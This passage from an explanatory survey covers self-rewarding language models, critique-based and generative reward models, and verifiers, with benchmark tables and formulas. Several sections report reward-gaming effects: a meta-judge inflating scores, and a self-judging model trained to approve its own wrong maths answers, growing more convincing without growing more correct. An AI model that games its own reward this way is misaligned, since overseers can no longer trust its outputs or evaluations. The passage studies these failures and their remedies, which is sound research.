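The best and worst answers, A and D, form a preference pair, while B and C go unused. If the top and bottom averages were equal, the researchers would discard the prompt. DPO then trains M1 to favour A over D. Training on 3,964 such pairs turned M1 into M2. M2 then answered new prompts and judged its own answers, which yielded 6,942 pairs for training M3. A separate, fixed model wrote the new prompts.

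The pair records only that A scored higher than D. Training doesn't use the 1.67-point margin or the written justifications. So after M1 the model is not trained directly on judging, and its judging can improve only as a side effect of learning to write better answers.

### What the loop improved

On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The table lists the win rates alongside three other measurements. Judging accuracy is the share of reply pairs that the model ranked the same way people did, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems.

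| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Answer length relative to M1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Judging accuracy | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

M3's win rate put it ahead of Claude 2 and one version of GPT-4 on the leaderboard. But its answers were more than twice as long as M1's, and these win rates are not corrected for length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain some of the gain. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and found that the later models did better. Human readers can favour long answers too, so this check does not rule out an effect of length.

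Training on evaluation examples, which the researchers had filtered by human rankings, raised the model's accuracy as a judge from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-training then added only 3.0 points, so most of the improvement came from human judgements. The researchers suggest that the later gain came from better instruction-following in general, since judging a response also involves following instructions.

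The loop did not improve AlpacaEval results in mathematics or logical reasoning, and GSM8K accuracy fell slightly. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and note that the Open Assistant prompts contain little reasoning. The judging prompt may also have contributed, because none of its five points explicitly requires a correct answer.

### Errors that reinforce themselves

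One objection is that nothing outside the loop corrects the judge's errors. If M1 overrates confident but wrong answers, DPO makes such answers more common, and M2 may overrate them too. A milder objection is that progress stops once the judge can no longer tell the policy's better answers from its worse ones. Yuan and colleagues ran only three rounds, expected the gains to level off eventually, and left open whether the model would learn to exploit its own judging.

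*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) addresses the milder version, the levelling-off. Its researchers attributed this to the model's lack of practice at judging, so they added a third role, the meta-judge. The model wrote 11 verdicts on each answer, then acted as meta-judge, comparing the verdicts and picking the better ones. The researchers used DPO to train it on these pairs of verdicts as well as on pairs of answers. To stop answers from getting longer, they preferred the shortest answer among those with similarly high scores.

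Four rounds of training raised Llama 3 8B's AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, now corrected for length, from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding with the same length control reached 35.5%, and its last round added only 0.6 points. These results support both the worry that self-rewarding levels off and the proposed remedy.

But the meta-judge soon developed a bias toward higher scores. It chose the verdict with the higher score in 63% of comparisons at first and in 98% one round later. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds. It improved little at evaluating answers from other models.

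Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found signs that the verdicts were unreliable from the start. A model trained with DPO contains a second, implicit reward, which is high for answers that training has made more likely. In a self-rewarding Mistral 7B, this reward and the prompted judge disagreed on about half of all pairs, as often as two random judges would. They disagreed almost as often on pairs the model had just trained on, where the implicit reward mostly reproduces the previous round's verdicts. The judge had therefore apparently reversed many of those verdicts.

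Zhou and colleagues trained the two rewards to agree and used only the pairs on which both agreed. They report a 14% improvement in length-controlled win rate. Their method filters out noise, but both rewards come from the same model and can share its mistakes.

A mathematical reply came in January 2026 from Fu, Wang and colleagues, in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. They prove that, under certain assumptions, repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model: its influence fades exponentially with the number of rounds, and the remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples per round. Their model has no judging prompt, however. The reward for an answer y to a prompt x is the log-probability that the current policy π_t gives it:

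$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

"Error" here means that the final model lacks confidence in its own most likely answer. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives Sydney a probability of 0.6 and Canberra 0.4. If the reward and the penalty for drifting from the current model have equal weight, an ideal update squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. Sydney's probability rises to 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96. This counts as success under the theorem, even though the correct answer is Canberra. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". The theorem therefore guarantees growing confidence, but leaves open whether the loop that Yuan and colleagues ran makes answers more accurate or more appealing to people.

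In a July 2026 experiment reported in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer GSM8K problems without showing its reasoning and judge its own answers, then trained it on the verdicts with DPO. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the approval rate barely changed relative to accuracy, so the self-judging caused the increase. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training.

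Zhou deliberately suppressed the reasoning to keep accuracy low, because the gap between approval and accuracy can never exceed the share of wrong answers. With chain of thought, the model began at 76–88% accuracy, and the gap was only about 9–13 percentage points. Requiring the judge to commit to its own solution before assessing the candidate's helped even more, reducing the share of wrong answers it approved from 71.9% to 1.2%. Reference-guided grading had used the same idea in 2023.

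Zhu, Jiang and colleagues tested the objection most directly in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (November 2026). They ran the 2024 recipe for three rounds on safety questions, using GPT-5's assessments as the standard. Three models improved, including Llama 3.1 8B, whose answer quality rose from 89.9% to 92.2%. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B fell from 88.6% to 45.4%. Before training, the 8B model's verdicts on its own answers matched GPT-5's 84.8% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the 3B model.

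Zhu and colleagues then corrupted some of the 8B model's verdicts, which lowered the initial match to 72.1%, and compared two versions of the loop with the same first round. Over the next two rounds, quality fell only another 0.1 points when a frozen judge took over, but 12.8 points when the model kept judging itself and so learned to judge from the bad labels. For this model, the loop stopped improving quality when the initial match fell to about 80%, though the threshold varies with the model and the task.

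## Critiques before scores, and the generative verifiers, from August 2024

Prompted judges could explain their verdicts, but in mid-2024 they were generally worse at picking the preferred answer than scalar reward models trained on preference pairs. One way to combine the two is to give a scalar reward model a written critique along with the answer. In May 2024, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues did this with critiques from other language models (*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*). Good critiques made the reward models more accurate and let them learn from fewer human labels. But a second model had to critique each answer before the reward model could score it.

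### Critique-out-Loud

In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (August 2024), Ankner, Paul and colleagues trained one model to both critique answers and score them. They kept the language model's text-output layer and added a reward layer beside it. The model first writes a critique of the answer, and the reward layer then computes a score from the prompt, the answer and the critique. The design is a hybrid because the model reasons in text but its score comes from a separate layer.

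For training data, Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote two answers to each prompt. The much larger Llama 3.1 405B chose the better answer and wrote a critique of each, which the paper calls an oracle critique. Training then took three steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 model to imitate the oracle critiques.
2. The fine-tuned model wrote its own critiques of all the answers, and these replaced the oracle's.
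3. The researchers added the reward layer and trained the whole model on its own critiques.

The last step minimizes a joint loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+, c^+) - r(x, y^-, c^-)\big) + \lambda L_{\text{critique}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are the better and worse answers, and c⁺ and c⁻ are their critiques. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, except that the score r also depends on the critique. The second term, weighted by λ, is the next-token prediction loss on the critiques. It keeps the model able to write critiques while it learns to score.

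The second step matters because the finished model scores new answers without the oracle. A reward layer trained on the 405B model's critiques would then have to use critiques from a much smaller model, which presumably makes more mistakes. Training on the smaller model's own critiques lets the reward layer learn how much weight to give them.

Ankner and colleagues tested their models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They also used the models for Best-of-16 selection on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. The table gives differences in percentage points.

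| | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy, compared with a scalar reward model | +4.65 | +5.84 |
| Change in that accuracy after training on oracle critiques instead | −5.60 | −3.03 |
| Best-of-16 win rate, compared with a scalar reward model | +1.84 | +0.89 |
| Change in that win rate after training on oracle critiques instead | −3.31 | −1.56 |

With the reward layer trained on oracle critiques, both model sizes would have done worse than an ordinary scalar reward model at Best-of-16. Writing a critique helped on that test only when the reward layer was trained on the same kind of critique it would later receive.

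The gains in Best-of-16 win rate were also much smaller than those on RewardBench, and Llama 3.1 405B judged the responses. Llama had labelled the training pairs for both kinds of reward model, but only Critique-out-Loud had learned from Llama's explanations too. The higher win rates therefore show closer agreement with Llama's preferences, which people may not share.

Self-consistency, which here meant averaging the scores from up to 16 critiques, raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions by at most 0.70 points for the 8B model and 0.49 for the 70B model. It did not help in the other categories or in Best-of-N, which fits Lee and colleagues' negative result with a prompted judge. Among the reasoning questions, only those with answers of one or two sentences improved consistently. On longer answers, the 8B model's accuracy fell when it used more than eight critiques.

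### A verifier that answers yes or no

That same month, in *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) built a verifier with no reward layer, for Best-of-N on problems with a right answer. The simplest version is given a problem, a proposed solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" They fine-tuned it by ordinary next-token prediction to answer "Yes" or "No", and used the probability of "Yes" as the score.

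A second version writes out a check of the solution before it answers. In one example, Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix for $10 and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each before a 20% bundle discount. The proposed solution leaves out the "each", so it prices the bundle at $8 and gets savings of $42. A scalar verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999, while the generative verifier calculated that the bundle costs $16 and gave it 0.0015.

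Since a written check can itself contain mistakes, the researchers sampled 32 checks of each solution and averaged the probabilities of "Yes":

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(\text{Yes})$$

Suppose three checks of a wrong solution give probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.03, because the first check misses the error. The average is 0.34. If three checks of a correct solution give 0.90, 0.97 and 0.35, the average is 0.74, so the correct solution wins. With only the first check of each, the wrong solution would have won by 0.95 to 0.90.

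Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the checks used for training on GSM8K. Keeping only the checks that reach the right verdict still leaves many poor ones, because a guess between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore also gave Gemini a reference solution with the correct final answer, which made errors easier to find. They removed the reference before fine-tuning because the verifier would not have one in use.

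A 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 verifier, choosing among 16 solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro, raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. The same verifier, trained only on grade-school maths, raised the share on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 28% to 44.6% when choosing among 32 solutions.

Both starting figures are for a single solution with no verifier, so they overstate what the generative design contributes. Results on maths questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, separate the two effects:

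| | One solution | Scalar verifier | Generative verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High school maths | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College maths | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

The scalar verifier, also trained on grade-school maths, accounted for more than half of the gain in every row. The generative verifier's advantage was larger on the two harder subjects. On MATH, it matched the scalar verifier's Best-of-32 result with 6.4 times fewer solutions.

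Most of this advantage came from the written reasoning. A generative verifier that answered "Yes" or "No" immediately performed about as well as a scalar one or slightly better. Training also mattered. On GSM8K, fine-tuned Gemma verifiers of every size tested, down to 2 billion parameters, beat Gemini 1.0 Pro as a prompted judge with the same number of votes. The Gemma verifiers were trained on checks that Gemini wrote with access to a reference solution, which it didn't have as a judge.

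Keeping the text-output layer also let Zhang and colleagues train the verifier to write correct solutions. A moderate amount of this training improved its verification, but too much made it worse.

### Generative reward models for preferences

Many requests have no single correct answer. In *Generative Reward Models* (October 2024), Mahan, Phung and colleagues trained a judge to compare two answers, using preference pairs but no reference solutions or human critiques. They started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a prompt based on MT-Bench's. One version of the judge named the better answer immediately, and others reasoned first.

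To get reasoning to train on, they adapted the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a method from 2022. The model judged each pair, and they fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to the labelled preference. Accuracy on held-out pairs barely changed, from about 67.8% before training to 67.4% after. A second version, STaR-DPO, paired reasoning that reached the right verdict with reasoning that reached the wrong one, and used DPO to train the model to favour the former.

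The researchers trained separate judges on UltraFeedback, which covers general requests, and UltraInteract, which covers maths, code and logic. They tested each judge on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on RewardBench, whose pairs came from other sources.

| Training data and test | Scalar reward model | Prompted judge | STaR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | 73–74% | 67.8% | 73.9% |
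| UltraFeedback, then RewardBench | below 78.9% | 77.8% | 81.9% |
| UltraInteract, held-out pairs | about 94% | 68.8% | 90.2% |
| UltraInteract, then RewardBench reasoning | below 50% | 76.6% | 87.2% |

STaR-DPO did no better than a scalar reward model on familiar data, and somewhat worse on UltraInteract. It did better on unfamiliar data, especially after training on UltraInteract, which left the scalar model worse than chance on new reasoning questions. On the rest of RewardBench, the STaR-DPO judge trained on UltraInteract scored 75.0%, slightly below the untrained judge's 78.0%.

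The generative scores also come from 32 votes per comparison. After UltraFeedback training, voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench, more than STaR-DPO's 3.0-point lead over the judge trained to answer without reasoning, which scored 78.9%. A single chain of thought would apparently have given no advantage. After UltraInteract training, the lead on reasoning questions was much too large for voting to explain.

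Mahan and colleagues also trained a judge entirely on reasoning from GPT-4, a stronger model. It scored 70.5% on RewardBench, below the prompted judge it started from. When GPT-4 supplied only the first round of training data and the judge wrote the rest, accuracy reached 78.3%. Ankner and colleagues had found the same benefit from a model's own critiques. Another model's reasoning can still work well, since Zhang and colleagues' Gemma verifiers learned from Gemini's checks. They did not train a verifier on checks written by Gemma, however, so it is unclear whether those would have worked better.

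### What the three papers took from earlier work

Zhang and colleagues borrow most clearly from Zheng and colleagues in their use of reference solutions. They call their method for producing the checks they train on "similar to" Zheng and colleagues' reference-guided grading, and elsewhere use the same name for it. But they use the reference to prepare the judge's training data instead of putting it in the judge's prompt.

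Earlier work had also asked models to reason before giving a verdict. Ankner and colleagues name Ye and colleagues' critique-assisted reward models as the work most similar to their own, and cite LLM-as-a-judge as evidence that reasoning first helps. Mahan and colleagues adapted Zheng and colleagues' prompt. They also credit *Constitutional AI* with using feedback from language models, and Prometheus with training a smaller model to write feedback and then a score.

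*Constitutional AI* had already averaged over five sampled chains of thought, but Ankner et al. and Zhang et al. both cite the 2022 paper that introduced self-consistency for solving problems, so their resemblance to *Constitutional AI* probably reflects a shared source.

It is least clear whether Zhang and colleagues took the idea of using token probabilities as scores from earlier work. *Constitutional AI* and Lee and colleagues' direct RLAIF had both used them already, but Zhang and colleagues cite *Constitutional AI* only as an example of prompting a model to judge, and they do not cite Lee and colleagues. The probability of the next token is an obvious score to take from a language model, so they may well have arrived at it independently.

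The three projects developed in parallel. Zhang and colleagues describe Critique-out-Loud as concurrent work, and Mahan and colleagues say the same of both August papers.

### Comparisons at equal compute

Comparing verifiers on the same number of solutions hides the cost of writing the checks. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, counted that cost. Two of them had also worked on *Generative Verifiers*. If a model writes S solutions and checks each one V times, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, the compute is proportional to

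$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

Their fine-tuned verifier's checks could be twice as long as a solution. At that length, writing a solution and checking it 32 times took 65 times as much compute as writing it alone.

The alternative was to use all the compute to generate more solutions and take the most common final answer. On MATH, with Llama 3.1 8B, the generative verifier needed eight times as much compute to match this vote. It eventually beat the vote's best result by 3.8%, but with 128 times the compute. Verification helped most on hard problems, but it was worthwhile only if compute was left over after the vote stopped improving, at about 128 solutions.

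*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared scalar and generative verifiers on problems from the 2025 AIME, a US high-school maths competition. Generating 32 solutions to a problem took about 2.0 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations. Scoring them with a scalar verifier added 2% to that total, while checking each solution once with a generative verifier added more than 150%.

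On its own, the scalar verifier had a Best-of-32 accuracy of 60.8%, below the 66.6% from taking the most common answer. Combining its scores with this vote gave 69.1%. The combination beat the generative verifier, which also used the vote, at every compute budget below about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly enough to write and score 34 solutions. Above that, more solutions helped less and the generative verifier did better. The crossover depends partly on model size, since the scalar verifier had 1.5 billion parameters and the generative one 32 billion. A smaller generative verifier might overtake the combination at a lower budget if it stayed accurate.

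### Judges as a source of reward

None of the three 2024 papers trained a policy with its reward model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) did so for creative writing. Lile and Rafailov had also worked on *Generative Reward Models*. In the 2026 paper, the policy wrote two stories per prompt, a judge chose between them, and the policy was trained on the choices with DPO. A separate 32-billion-parameter model, trained on Reddit votes for stories, rated the results.

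Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed test at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but judges that answered immediately produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched settings. More training could also make a reasoning judge less useful. A version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Lee and colleagues had seen a similar mismatch between accuracy and usefulness in 2023.

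The experiment does not isolate reasoning as the cause, because the researchers trained the two kinds of judge with different methods. The rating model also answered without reasoning, so it may have shared preferences with the judges that answered immediately. Another model compared 80 pairs of stories from two of the settings and preferred those from policies trained with the immediate-answer judges in 42, close to an even split.

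### Right verdicts with unsound reasons

A judge can reach the right verdict through faulty reasoning. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the verifier correctly rejects a solution that divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours. But it also marks the previous step as wrong, then recalculates it and gets the same total of 7.5 hours.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges gave the same reasons as human experts. In one comparison of two sets of adverts, the experts listed four points, including a missing product name and a broken length limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the right set, but o3 identified three of the four points, while o3-mini identified none and praised the winning set's emoji. The best of the 19 models tested gave only about 40% of the experts' reasons. A judge can give a good reason that the experts did not list,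 so this figure probably understates how many of the model's reasons were sound.

Training on verdicts alone can make the problem worse. A comparison has only two possible outcomes, so a poor critique often precedes a correct verdict, and training then reinforces both. Wang and colleagues found that training on verdicts alone reduced agreement with human reasons. Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict raised that agreement from 25% to 37%.

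Human critiques are scarce, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used 12,000 of them to train a separate critic that lists the points a good critique should cover. During the judge's training, the critic counts how many of those points the judge's critique gets right (m), omits (u) or gets wrong (e). A correct verdict earns a reward of 1 plus a weighted bonus q, where

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

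A critique with two points right, one missing and one wrong would have a q of 4/7, or 0.57. A wrong verdict gets no bonus, however good the critique is.

With this bonus, 17.1% of a 12-billion-parameter judge's correct verdicts came with unreliable critiques, compared with 25.8% without it. GPT-5.5 rated each critique's agreement with the main arguments of the human critique from 0 to 1, and a critique counted as unreliable if it scored 0.5 or less. A policy trained with this judge also scored higher for creative writing on Arena-Hard v2, a successor to the benchmark Ankner and colleagues used. It scored 21.4, compared with 19.2 for a policy whose judge had learned from verdicts alone.
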